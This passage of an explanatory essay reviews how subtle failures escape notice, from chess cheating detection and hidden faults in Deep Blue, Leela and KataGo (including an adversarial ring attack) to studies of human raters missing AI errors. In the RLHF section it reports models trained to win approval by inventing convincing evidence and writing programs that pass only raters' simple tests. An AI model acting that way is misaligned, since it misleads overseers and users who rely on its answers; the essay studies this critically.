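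FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) records that experts found Nakamura's streaks consistent with normal human play. In July 2026 FIDE's ethics commission banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over his public statements about several players. A majority held that he had relied on a method that nobody had scientifically validated. The commission also found that the experts could not definitively prove the method unreliable, because he had not fully disclosed it. Kramnik maintained that he had asked for investigations and accused no one. The chair dissented on several charges, arguing that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation. The decision was open to appeal.

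### Detection when help is sparse

In real cases, analysts seldom know which moves came from an engine. Turk and Polson therefore simulated players and controlled the number of assisted moves. Unlike Regan's test, theirs accounts for how accuracy and difficulty change together during a game.

When half the moves in a 40-move game were assisted, the test had an area under the curve of 0.78, meaning it rated a randomly chosen assisted game as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 78 per cent of the time. With no assisted moves, it did no better than chance.

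Turk and Polson combine evidence across games by starting each player with a score of 1 and multiplying it after every game. A game so unusual that only 1 in 100 honest games would match it multiplies the score by about 4.5, while a typical game multiplies it by about 0.64. The test flags a player whose score reaches 100. An honest player has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever being flagged, even if officials check the score after every game.

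| Assisted moves per 40-move game | Chance of a flag within 40 games |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | about 0 |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

Detection becomes dependable only when an engine chooses more than about a fifth to a third of a player's moves. These figures rest on a lenient standard for flagging players. If it flagged 1 honest player in 100, and 1 player in 10,000 cheated, it would flag about 100 honest players for every cheater. A threshold as strict as FIDE's would catch fewer cheaters. The results also come from a single test on artificial games, so they do not measure how well Regan's method works on real ones.

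Turk and Polson warn that the absence of a flag is not evidence of innocence. How reassuring it is depends on the test's statistical power. After 40 games without a flag, the odds that a player had engine help on 12 moves per game fall to about a fifth of their earlier value. The odds of help on 8 moves per game fall by only about 15 per cent, and the odds of help on 5 or fewer hardly change.

Yet a few engine moves can have a large effect on results. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, ran games between two copies of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500, with a full-strength engine available to help White. White averaged 0.51 points per game without help, 0.71 with one well-timed strong move and 0.82 with two. Under the Elo formula, these gains are worth about 140 and 255 rating points. With one strong move at a random moment, White averaged 0.512, no real improvement.

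People are worse than engines at winning from good positions, so Keren estimates that one well-timed move would raise a human player's score to about 0.63. He has not yet tested this in games between people. The *Los Angeles Times* article "A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play" (2022) likewise reports that advice on a move or two can be enough for some strong players to win.

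Extra wins do show up in a player's results. A player who averages 0.71 points per game instead of the expected 0.51 gains eight extra points over 40 games, a difference of about 2.5 standard deviations. But a fast-improving junior could have the same results, and FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it is based only on someone playing above their rating.

A sparse signal is hard to find because halving the rate of extra matches quadruples the number of moves needed to reach the same z-score. In the earlier example, 33 extra matches in 250 moves gave an adjusted score of 4. At half that rate, 250 moves would give a score of 2, and reaching 4 would take 1,000 moves.

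### Comparison with rare failures of AI systems

Someone who rates one AI answer, like an opponent in one chess game, sees too little to notice that something happens slightly too often. An analyst with thousands of logged answers could find the excess if they had a good model of what normally happens. As in chess, a failure confined to a few cases would barely change the average, and most alarms about a very rare failure could be false.

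The comparison does not hold when a checker can recognise a single failure. One wrong departure time proves that a railway program can give wrong times, whereas playing an engine's best move once proves nothing, because a person might have found it. This evidence also accumulates faster, since halving the failure rate only doubles the number of runs needed to find a failure.

Chess analysts can use an engine to evaluate every move, while many AI evaluators have no comparably reliable reference. The chess test is also designed to detect unusually good play, so it would not flag a player for making absurd mistakes. A model of human play could help find such mistakes by identifying moves that almost no person would make, but analysts would have to examine those moves individually.

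A fair-play analyst must work with the games a suspect has already played, but AI evaluators can choose the test conditions. For example, an evaluator who suspects that the railway program fails on public holidays can ask it about every holiday in the calendar.

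## Weaknesses that human opponents did not reveal in chess and Go programs

People who play against a program usually want to win, not to find all its weaknesses. Losing players tend to resign, and players who see a strange move from a strong program may assume they have missed the move's point. A program can therefore have an excellent record against people and still have serious faults. In several well-documented cases, finding the fault required more than ordinary play.

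### Deep Blue's random move

In May 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov won the first of the six games. Deep Blue was losing late in that game when it made a rook move so bad that its team resigned immediately. In a radio story by Stephanie Foo, *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, recalled that it had been calculating a move that would prolong the game but switched at the last second to a different one, which he described as random and caused by a bug.

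Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief designer, gave the same explanation in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. A forum member quoted the passages in an online discussion with Robert Hyatt titled *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* The bug was in how the program managed its time. It had already made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training game, and a programmer fixed it the night after game one. Hyatt, who had proofread Hsu's manuscript years earlier, at first dismissed the story of a random move as nonsense, but accepted it after reading the passages.

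Some news reports, including one that MacSurfer excerpted, describe the random choice as a fallback for when the machine could not pick a move. But Campbell remembered that Deep Blue had already found a reasonable move.

The move's effect on Kasparov is much less certain. The statistician Nate Silver argued in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* that it badly shook Kasparov's confidence, and in a 2014 documentary he described it as "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good" (Friedel, *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*). In Boyd's retelling (*Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*), Kasparov spent the evening puzzling over the move and used his own chess computer to look for an explanation. He decided that the apparent blunder was meant to tempt him into a long, losing sequence and showed how deeply Deep Blue was calculating.

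Campbell knew about the bug directly, but he had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up to analyse the move. He suggested that Kasparov overestimated the machine as a result, but called this his own theory, which only Kasparov could confirm. Kasparov denied it through his aide Mig Greengard, who had his permission to tell Foo that he thought the idea ridiculous and that the move had not affected his later play. Hyatt also still regarded the supposed effect as "idle speculation".

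Greengard wrote that the damage was done in game two. Kasparov set a trap that computers normally fell into, but Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong move. Later in the game, Deep Blue made a mistake that might have let Kasparov draw, but he resigned without testing it. Greengard explained that Kasparov would have considered a miscalculation possible against a person, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt".

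In *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver (2014) calls that mistake the biggest oversight of the match. Deep Blue's logs, which IBM released in 2000, show that the machine evaluated its position as about 1.6 pawns better. Komodo 8, a much stronger modern engine, put the advantage at 0.4 after a few seconds. In 1997, grandmasters, computer experts and several chess programs took some time to confirm the error. Whether Kasparov could have forced a draw is still disputed. One reader of the article replied that a deeper search with Komodo finds no draw by perpetual check, so Kasparov would still have had to defend an ending a pawn down.

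Grandmasters did find some of Deep Blue's weaknesses when IBM brought them in to test the machine. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell said that they played against it and then discussed with the engineers how to fix the weak points they found. The time-management bug also appeared in a game against Kasparov, but he saw only the move on the board. The engineers could recognise the bug because they knew which move the program had intended.

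### A rating 600 points lower against bots

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a chess program that does not search ahead (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They took positions from ten million human games on Lichess, had Stockfish value every legal move in them, and trained a neural network on the resulting 15.3 billion valuations. The network predicts the chance of winning for each legal move in a new position, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction. Unlike Maia, the network learned nothing about which moves people choose, because the human games supplied only the positions.

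The largest version earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was 2299. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the higher-rated player would score about 97 per cent against the lower-rated one.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. People tend to resign when the program has an overwhelming advantage, while bots play on. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The program also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do. The last explanation rests on a chess master's informal analysis of some of the program's games.

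Resignations matter because the program had trouble finishing games it was winning. The researchers had sorted the valuations into 128 bands of winning chances and put every forced checkmate in the top band, whether it took two moves or twenty. When several moves fall into that band, the program has little basis for choosing between them. It also has no record of its earlier moves, so it can begin one winning plan and switch to another on the next turn. In a game against a person rated 2145, a small version of the program chose a five-move checkmate when a three-move checkmate was available. The longer checkmate still wins if the program completes it, but each delay gives the program another chance to draw or even lose.

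Some arithmetic suggests that this cannot account for the whole gap. Suppose the program reaches a winning position in 80 of 100 games and loses the other 20. If its opponents always resign those 80 games, it scores 80 points. If they play on and a tenth of its wins become draws, it scores 76, which lowers its Elo rating by about 40 points. If all 80 wins became draws, its rating would fall by about 310 points. For a program that reached winning positions in 95 of 100 games, the drops would be about 125 and 530 points. The program would have had to lose many won games outright for poor finishing to lower its rating by nearly 600 points.

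The researchers had also reduced the problem before measuring the program's strength. When the network gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99 per cent, they checked this with Stockfish and then played Stockfish's choice among the five. The program therefore had an engine's help in its easiest wins during the games used to rate it.

Testing another program against both groups would show how much of the gap comes from the rating pools. Stockfish, with the time limit used to produce the training valuations, was rated 2713 against bots, but the study did not test it against people. If it had also rated about 600 points higher against people, there would be little need to explain the gap by the network's tactical slips and poor finishing. A smaller difference would suggest that people were missing weaknesses that bots exploited.

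### Won games that end in repetition

In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times. The DeepMind network receives the current position but almost no information about earlier ones, so it cannot detect a repetition. The researchers added a separate check that lowers a move's predicted winning chance to 50 per cent if the move would make a position occur for the third time. The program still cannot plan several moves ahead to avoid being forced into a draw.

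Maia has shown a similar weakness. In the Lichess post *Common bugs of Lichess bots*, a user gives two examples of the "threefold repetition bug". In the first, the account maia9 had a completely winning position. The second comes from maia9_10n, a stronger version that examines ten positions before each move instead of one. These two selected games show that the bug occurs, but not how often.

Maia's resemblance to human players is probably not the cause of this fault. The same post describes a conventional engine, ChessChildren, that searches a million positions a second and still repeats moves when it could give checkmate in one. The author's remedy is to keep a list of earlier positions and treat a repetition as a draw during the search. A program without this step can have the fault however humanlike its other moves are.

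Other bots in the post fail at tasks that human players learn early. The bot larrybot could have won easily by promoting a pawn to a queen, but it drew some 82 moves later under the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. UltraBrick had a king and two queens against a lone king and drew by repetition. An opponent who resigned at the start of either ending would not have learned that the bot was unable to win it.

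Repeated play can also expose a program that always answers a given position with the same move. The post's author missed a chance to win a piece against one such bot, sargon-4ply, found the move with Stockfish, and played the same opening again. The second game led to an easily winning ending that the author could then reach at will. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that opponents might find similar weaknesses in their program, since it also plays with almost no random variation.

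### Forgotten puzzles in Leela

A program can also miss a winning move that part of its network has already found. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines the 15-layer network that suggests moves to the chess engine Leela. To see which move the network would choose at an intermediate layer, the researchers removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the part that normally produces the final choice.

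Sandmann and colleagues tested a chess network on puzzles from Lichess, each with one clearly best line of play. In some of them, an intermediate layer of the network ranked the correct move first, but the final output was a different move. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 that were hard to solve without looking ahead. They kept a puzzle only if the network could find the rest of the solution when given the correct first move.

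About 87 per cent of the solutions to these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and most began with a check or a capture. In 68.3 per cent of the puzzles, the network instead chose a quiet move, which neither captures a piece nor gives check. Some of the missed wins were simple. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, and about half of those took only two moves. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, a separate part of the network, which predicts the result of the game, rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen move.

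A quiet move in place of a sacrifice would often look like sensible caution to an opponent, since people miss sacrifices too. An analyst with an engine could see that the move was wrong, but needed access to the intermediate layers to discover that the network had found the right move.

The researchers then tested whether the network was still looking ahead in these positions. They changed its internal representation of individual squares and measured the effect on the probability of the correct move. Changing squares that mattered to later moves in the solution had a large effect, as it does in puzzles that the network solves. A simple classifier could also identify the third move of the solution from the network's internal state with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. The network therefore appears to have calculated the winning line and then chosen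 a different move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favored safe play. They tested this by steering the network, which meant altering its state at a late layer so that it placed less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

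The size of the recovery does not by itself prove that caution had suppressed solutions the network already had. Puzzles usually reward aggressive moves, so a push towards aggression could help even where no layer had found the answer. On the general set, steering solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved, so nearly half of the 519 newly solved puzzles came from the second group. The higher success rate on forgotten puzzles still supports the researchers' explanation, but a general increase in aggression seems to account for part of the effect.

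The final layer discards a winning sacrifice in some positions, but removing it would make the network much weaker overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the complete network had a rating of 2268, while the version that stopped one layer earlier had 1670.

Search usually corrects the mistake. In normal play, Leela uses the network's suggestions to decide which moves to explore, evaluates the resulting positions and plays the move it has explored most. When the researchers ran the search that Leela uses to generate training data, it explored the correct move more than any other in 99.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The normal engine also found the solutions with enough search, but it needed more than it would have with the second-to-last layer's suggestions. A player facing Leela at full strength would therefore seldom see this weakness, which would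 appear more often if the network ran with little or no search.

### An attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays far better than any human professional. It combines a neural network with search and learned mainly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) exposed a weakness in KataGo by training another program solely to beat it, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

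This adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it was weak enough that human amateurs could beat it. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring, and lost a large part of the board. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo explored ten million continuations per move.

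Once the researchers understood the attack, a person could carry it out. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without a computer's help during play. Human players could always have made the necessary moves, but they had no reason to try a plan that would fail against a competent amateur.

The obvious defense is to train the program on the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each.

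| Defense | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that people constructed from known attacks | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defenses stopped the original attack, but none withstood an adversary trained specifically against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular examples of the danger but not the general principle, which a human player can grasp from one lost game. These results date from 2024, and a program that resists these attacks would still need to be tested against new adversaries before anyone could call it robust.

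### What known weaknesses leave out

KataGo provides the clearest evidence that a program can beat people and still make a mistake that a competent person would avoid. But its makers did not train it to imitate people, so humanlike play cannot have hidden its weakness. The same is true of Deep Blue, Leela and the DeepMind program. Maia does imitate people, but conventional engines share its repetition fault. An experiment could test whether humanlike play hides faults by giving the same fault to a humanlike program and an ordinary engine of equal strength, then measuring how often opponents noticed it in each.

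The cases are also a biased sample, because a weakness can enter the record only after someone has found it. They show that human opponents can miss serious faults, but not what share they miss. Failures that opponents notice quickly may also be missing from the record, because developers fix them before release and nobody writes a paper about them. A program with no known weakness may be sound, or its opponents may never have looked for one.

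Two teams working independently could estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered by comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses in a program, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's weaknesses, so if every weakness is equally easy to find, it has probably found about half of all the weaknesses, which puts the total at about 20. The two lists contain 16 between them, which leaves about four undiscovered. But some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, and both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so this estimate will be too low. If both teams only played ordinary games against KataGo, neither would be likely to try the ring attack, and the estimate would not account for it.

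## Experiments on whether human raters catch wrong answers

Unlike the chess players in the earlier experiments, raters are asked to find an AI system's errors, so the errors they miss are better evidence of what people overlook. To count wrong approvals (incorrect outputs that a rater accepts), researchers need questions whose correct answers they know and the rater does not.

### Training a model to win approval

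In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. They hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge answers to questions about long stories. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs. The raters saw outputs from a model before and after training but didn't know which version had produced them.

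Raters had three minutes for each reading question. They saw the story, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), so a rater reading 250 words a minute could finish about a fifth of a story. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

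The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this kind of task, and the other on general preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests.

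| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong approvals, before and after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters approved more of the models' outputs after the models were trained, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setup, made more mistakes with the trained model, and in the first reading setup raters did worse than chance. Raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's outputs. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

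Wen and colleagues counted wrong approvals only on questions that both the trained and untrained models got wrong. Each reading question had two options, so both models argued for the same wrong answer and differed only in their arguments. The untrained model sometimes started by defending one option and ended up defending the other. The trained model kept its argument consistent and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that were not in the story.

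The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, and its clearer layout made the mistake easier to find.

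The experiment shows that raters can miss more errors when outputs become more persuasive. More persuasive outputs are not necessarily more humanlike, and nobody measured whether the trained models seemed more human.

### Flaws in the training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model's input included the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story.

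The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to check its answers, so training could reward little except a plausible argument. When the critics repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time, regardless of the question.

They then repaired the setup that used the general reward by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original experiment.

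The critics' follow-up test does not support their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original result. When they restored both flaws and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, as in the original experiment, but did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step must therefore account for part of the difference. The critics had too little computing power to test these changes separately. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would have approved the repaired model's wrong answers.

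The original study's first author told the critics that the story was deliberately withheld from the reward model, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. The critics reply that those judges had other help, and that the published paper did not mention withholding the story. A rater with three minutes resembles a reward model that cannot see the story, but a developer who wanted correct answers would avoid using either.

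The critique removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading to this degree. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll still accept that such training can reward misleading answers, and that released products have shown the problem. The critique does less damage to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics did not rerun that training.

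The raters had the full stories, yet they accepted the same wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often when the arguments for them changed. A flaw in the training affects what this result implies about how developers usually produce models, but the verdicts are still valid evidence that the raters were misled.

### Experts and planted errors

Researchers who plant errors know where they are and don't have to rely on a model to make them. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the scores that an AI system gave to teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, stated how far they agreed with it, and could change their own score. The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers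 had altered some of its scores by at least two points.

The researchers compared how much experts agreed with 26 scores altered to be wrong and with 80 that the AI had got right or nearly right. When an altered score was paired with a correct one, expert agreement was lower for the altered score in 77 per cent of comparisons (area under the curve 0.77). If a clear statement of disagreement counts as a flag, the experts flagged 44 per cent of the altered scores and 10 per cent of the correct ones.

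These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.13 and a criterion (c) of about +0.72, which means the experts clearly leaned towards approval. With a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71 per cent of the errors but also flagged 29 per cent of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, but still missed 45 per cent of the four-point ones, which moved a score from one end of the scale to the other.

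The experts revised only 21 per cent of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17 per cent after seeing a correct AI score. An expert who has already given a sensible score should usually keep it after seeing a bad one from the AI, so the low revision rate is weak evidence for Dong, Lin and Lee's conclusion that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. How often experts moved their scores towards a planted error is a more useful measure. They did so in 17 per cent of the revisions they made after seeing one, or about 11 of the 312 scores they gave alongside planted errors.

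The result probably overstates how well raters catch errors. They had scored every video themselves before seeing the AI's scores, so they could compare the two. The researchers had also discarded planted errors that an expert could not verify from the video alone. Experts can miss mistakes that haven't been filtered this way. In one video, the narrator of a biology lesson placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of cell division, when it happens before division begins. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge it.

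### When errors are rare

About a quarter of the scores in that comparison were wrong. If 1 output in 100 were wrong and the experts kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about 1 in 23 of the outputs they flagged would be wrong.

The best threshold rises as errors become rarer, and real people do become more reluctant to report something when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes it in people who label data for AI systems, for example by looking for diseased cells among healthy ones. When targets are rare, labellers answer "no" more often and miss a larger share of them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on monitoring, which finds that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as the watch gets longer.

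A rater who has just approved 200 correct answers is likely to be less alert to the next wrong one than a participant in a typical experiment, where a quarter or half of the answers are wrong. Such experiments may therefore underestimate the share of wrong answers that raters miss in everyday use, where a good system errs less often.

Adding raters helps less than it seems to. If three independent raters each catch 44 per cent of errors, a majority vote catches only 41 per cent, because at least two of them have to notice the same error. If a single flag sends an output for further checking, they catch 82 per cent of errors but also flag 27 per cent of correct outputs.

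These figures assume that each rater misses errors independently of the others. *Managing Cognitive Bias* warns that labellers who see the same low rate of targets tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors do not cancel out. Shared ignorance has a similar effect. Twelve experts accepted the mistake about DNA, and a thirteenth with the same background would probably have accepted it too.

### Deciding which answers to doubt

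People often reject AI advice that contradicts their own answer, even when the advice is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and judging news headlines. People rejected contradictory advice 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 66 per cent of the time when it was right.

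With wrong advice as the signal, these averages give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a criterion of about −0.63. People rejected most of the wrong advice largely because they rejected most advice that contradicted them. The AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases, so rejecting its advice this often lowered their accuracy.

Wen and colleagues' readers had the opposite problem and accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. One likely reason is that they had no time to work out their own answers. Without an answer to compare with the machine's, a person has to judge the machine's argument by how good it sounds. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

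Chatbot users can also look up an answer. In an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen. For each participant, the chatbot was wrong on three of the six. One question was which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but some participants saw Asian elephants as the chatbot's answer. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

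Most participants were consistent in whether they checked the chatbot's answers. On ordinary web pages, 82 people checked every question and 63 checked none. Whether an answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether they looked it up, probably because wrong answers looked no more doubtful than right ones.

Participants agreed much less with the chatbot's answer when they thought the question was hard for it. This effect was about as strong for right answers as for wrong ones, so the belief did little to help them tell the two apart. However, participants rated difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had just found the chatbot's mistake.

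People often judge what a system finds hard by generalising from its success at something else. A passenger who sees a clerk plan a journey with four changes can reasonably assume that the clerk can read a holiday timetable, because people who have the harder skill nearly always have the easier one. This reasoning fails for the imaginary railway program that goes wrong on every public holiday. It also failed for the Go program KataGo, which beat professionals but missed a threat that an amateur would have seen. A humanlike manner could encourage the mistake by making users think of the system as a clerk.

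Yazan and colleagues' data contain a weak test of such generalisation. Participants whose first answer from the chatbot was correct did not agree with it noticeably more in the rest of the experiment. But nobody told them whether that first answer was correct, so most did not have a known success or failure to learn from. A proper test would show people whether a system succeeded on some tasks and ask them to predict how it would do on others.

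### Confident wording, explanations and sources

A rater who cannot check an answer may judge it by its tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed several language models to answer in an authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and explaining how to do things. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a sample to estimate the true error rates.

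The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The instruction changed the content of the models' answers as well as their tone, so the crowdworkers were not judging the same facts in two tones. To account for this, the researchers compared the crowdworkers' error rates with their own, but they knew what they were testing and could have been biased too. The models are also several generations old, so the result is evidence about raters more than about current AI systems.

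A general impression of quality can also affect a judgement of fact. Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong request to check whether crowdworkers were paying attention. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, despite instructions to judge the facts independently of the request. A separate group scored overall quality and tended to give more assertive answers higher scores (a correlation of 0.68).

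In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied the contents of a model's answers in an experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation also made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, as would happen if they had become more inclined to accept any answer. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions had also exposed the untrained model in Wen and colleagues' reading task. If a model learns to avoid them, raters lose one of the few clues they can find without outside knowledge.

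The evidence on sources is less clear. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators. Citations help readers who open them, but otherwise may only make an answer look more authoritative. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot always gave links, but the linked pages made up only about 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages that participants visited.

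### The same answers in a more humanlike form

The most direct test of whether humanlike behavior hides errors is to show people the same right and wrong answers in more and less humanlike forms. The evidence is still thin, but four experiments in three studies come close to this design. On the whole, they indicate that people are more likely to accept wrong answers when the form is conversational or friendly. Their results differ on whether people also become more likely to accept right answers.

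*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants received short general-knowledge passages as a static encyclopedia entry, a chatbot reply that appeared on screen as if being typed, or speech from a voice assistant. The content was identical in all three forms, and half of each participant's passages contained errors.

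In both experiments, people distinguished accurate from inaccurate passages less well when they heard them from a voice assistant than when they read them in the encyclopedia. They also did less well with the typed chat than with the encyclopedia in the second experiment (p = 0.029), but the difference in the first was not significant (p = 0.21). The chat is a cleaner comparison than the voice assistant because readers can reread a suspicious sentence and listeners cannot. Participants also felt more strongly that they were dealing with an intelligent being when reading the chat than when reading the encyclopedia. Removing the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia made no difference, so the result did not depend on the brands' reputations.

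The newest of the three studies, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), showed 405 people four health claims. Two were true, such as that vitamin C does not prevent infections, and two were false, such as that 80 per cent of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Each participant saw all four claims in one format (online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts) and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

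| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format did not significantly change how credible people found true claims, but they found false claims more credible in a conversation with ChatGPT, and more credible still in a forum post. People therefore became worse at telling true from false, not just more trusting. The forum result suggests that the cause is something about conversation, or about seeming to hear from a person, rather than special trust in machines. Frequent users of language models were no less susceptible than others.

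Other differences between the formats could explain part of this. The article had a photograph, and the forum post came from a user whose name suggested medical expertise. There were also only two false claims, so a peculiarity of either could have a large effect.

Yazan and colleagues came closest to changing style alone. Half of their participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half used a warm one that rewrote the neutral chatbot's answers with emojis and emotional words but kept the same facts and links. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

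Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). It also nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with a right one, although that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Because the two effects are so similar, warmth may have made people more willing to agree in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the health experiment, by contrast, people did become worse at telling them apart.

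Participants with the warm chatbot did not score significantly lower than those with the neutral one on questions the chatbot got wrong. Agreement with the chatbot is a better measure of whether people caught the error, because each question had four options and a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The neutral chatbot was also fairly friendly, with an average warmth rating of 4.8 out of 7 against 5.7 for the warm one.

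A humanlike style can affect people even if they don't believe it makes a system more capable. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), an experiment in several countries, found that a more humanlike design made a chatbot seem more human but did not change how users rated the abilities that matter for factual accuracy. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) likewise found that humanlike wording made AI advisers seem more human but no more competent. A developer who asked users whether a more humanlike version seemed more accurate might therefore find no effect, even if they accepted more of its errors.

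Most of the wrong answers in the style experiments were mistakes that people also make. Yazan and colleagues chose the most common misleading answer in search results, and Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used existing health myths. Anderl and colleagues included some self-contradictory passages, which language models sometimes produce, but mixed them with ordinary factual errors.

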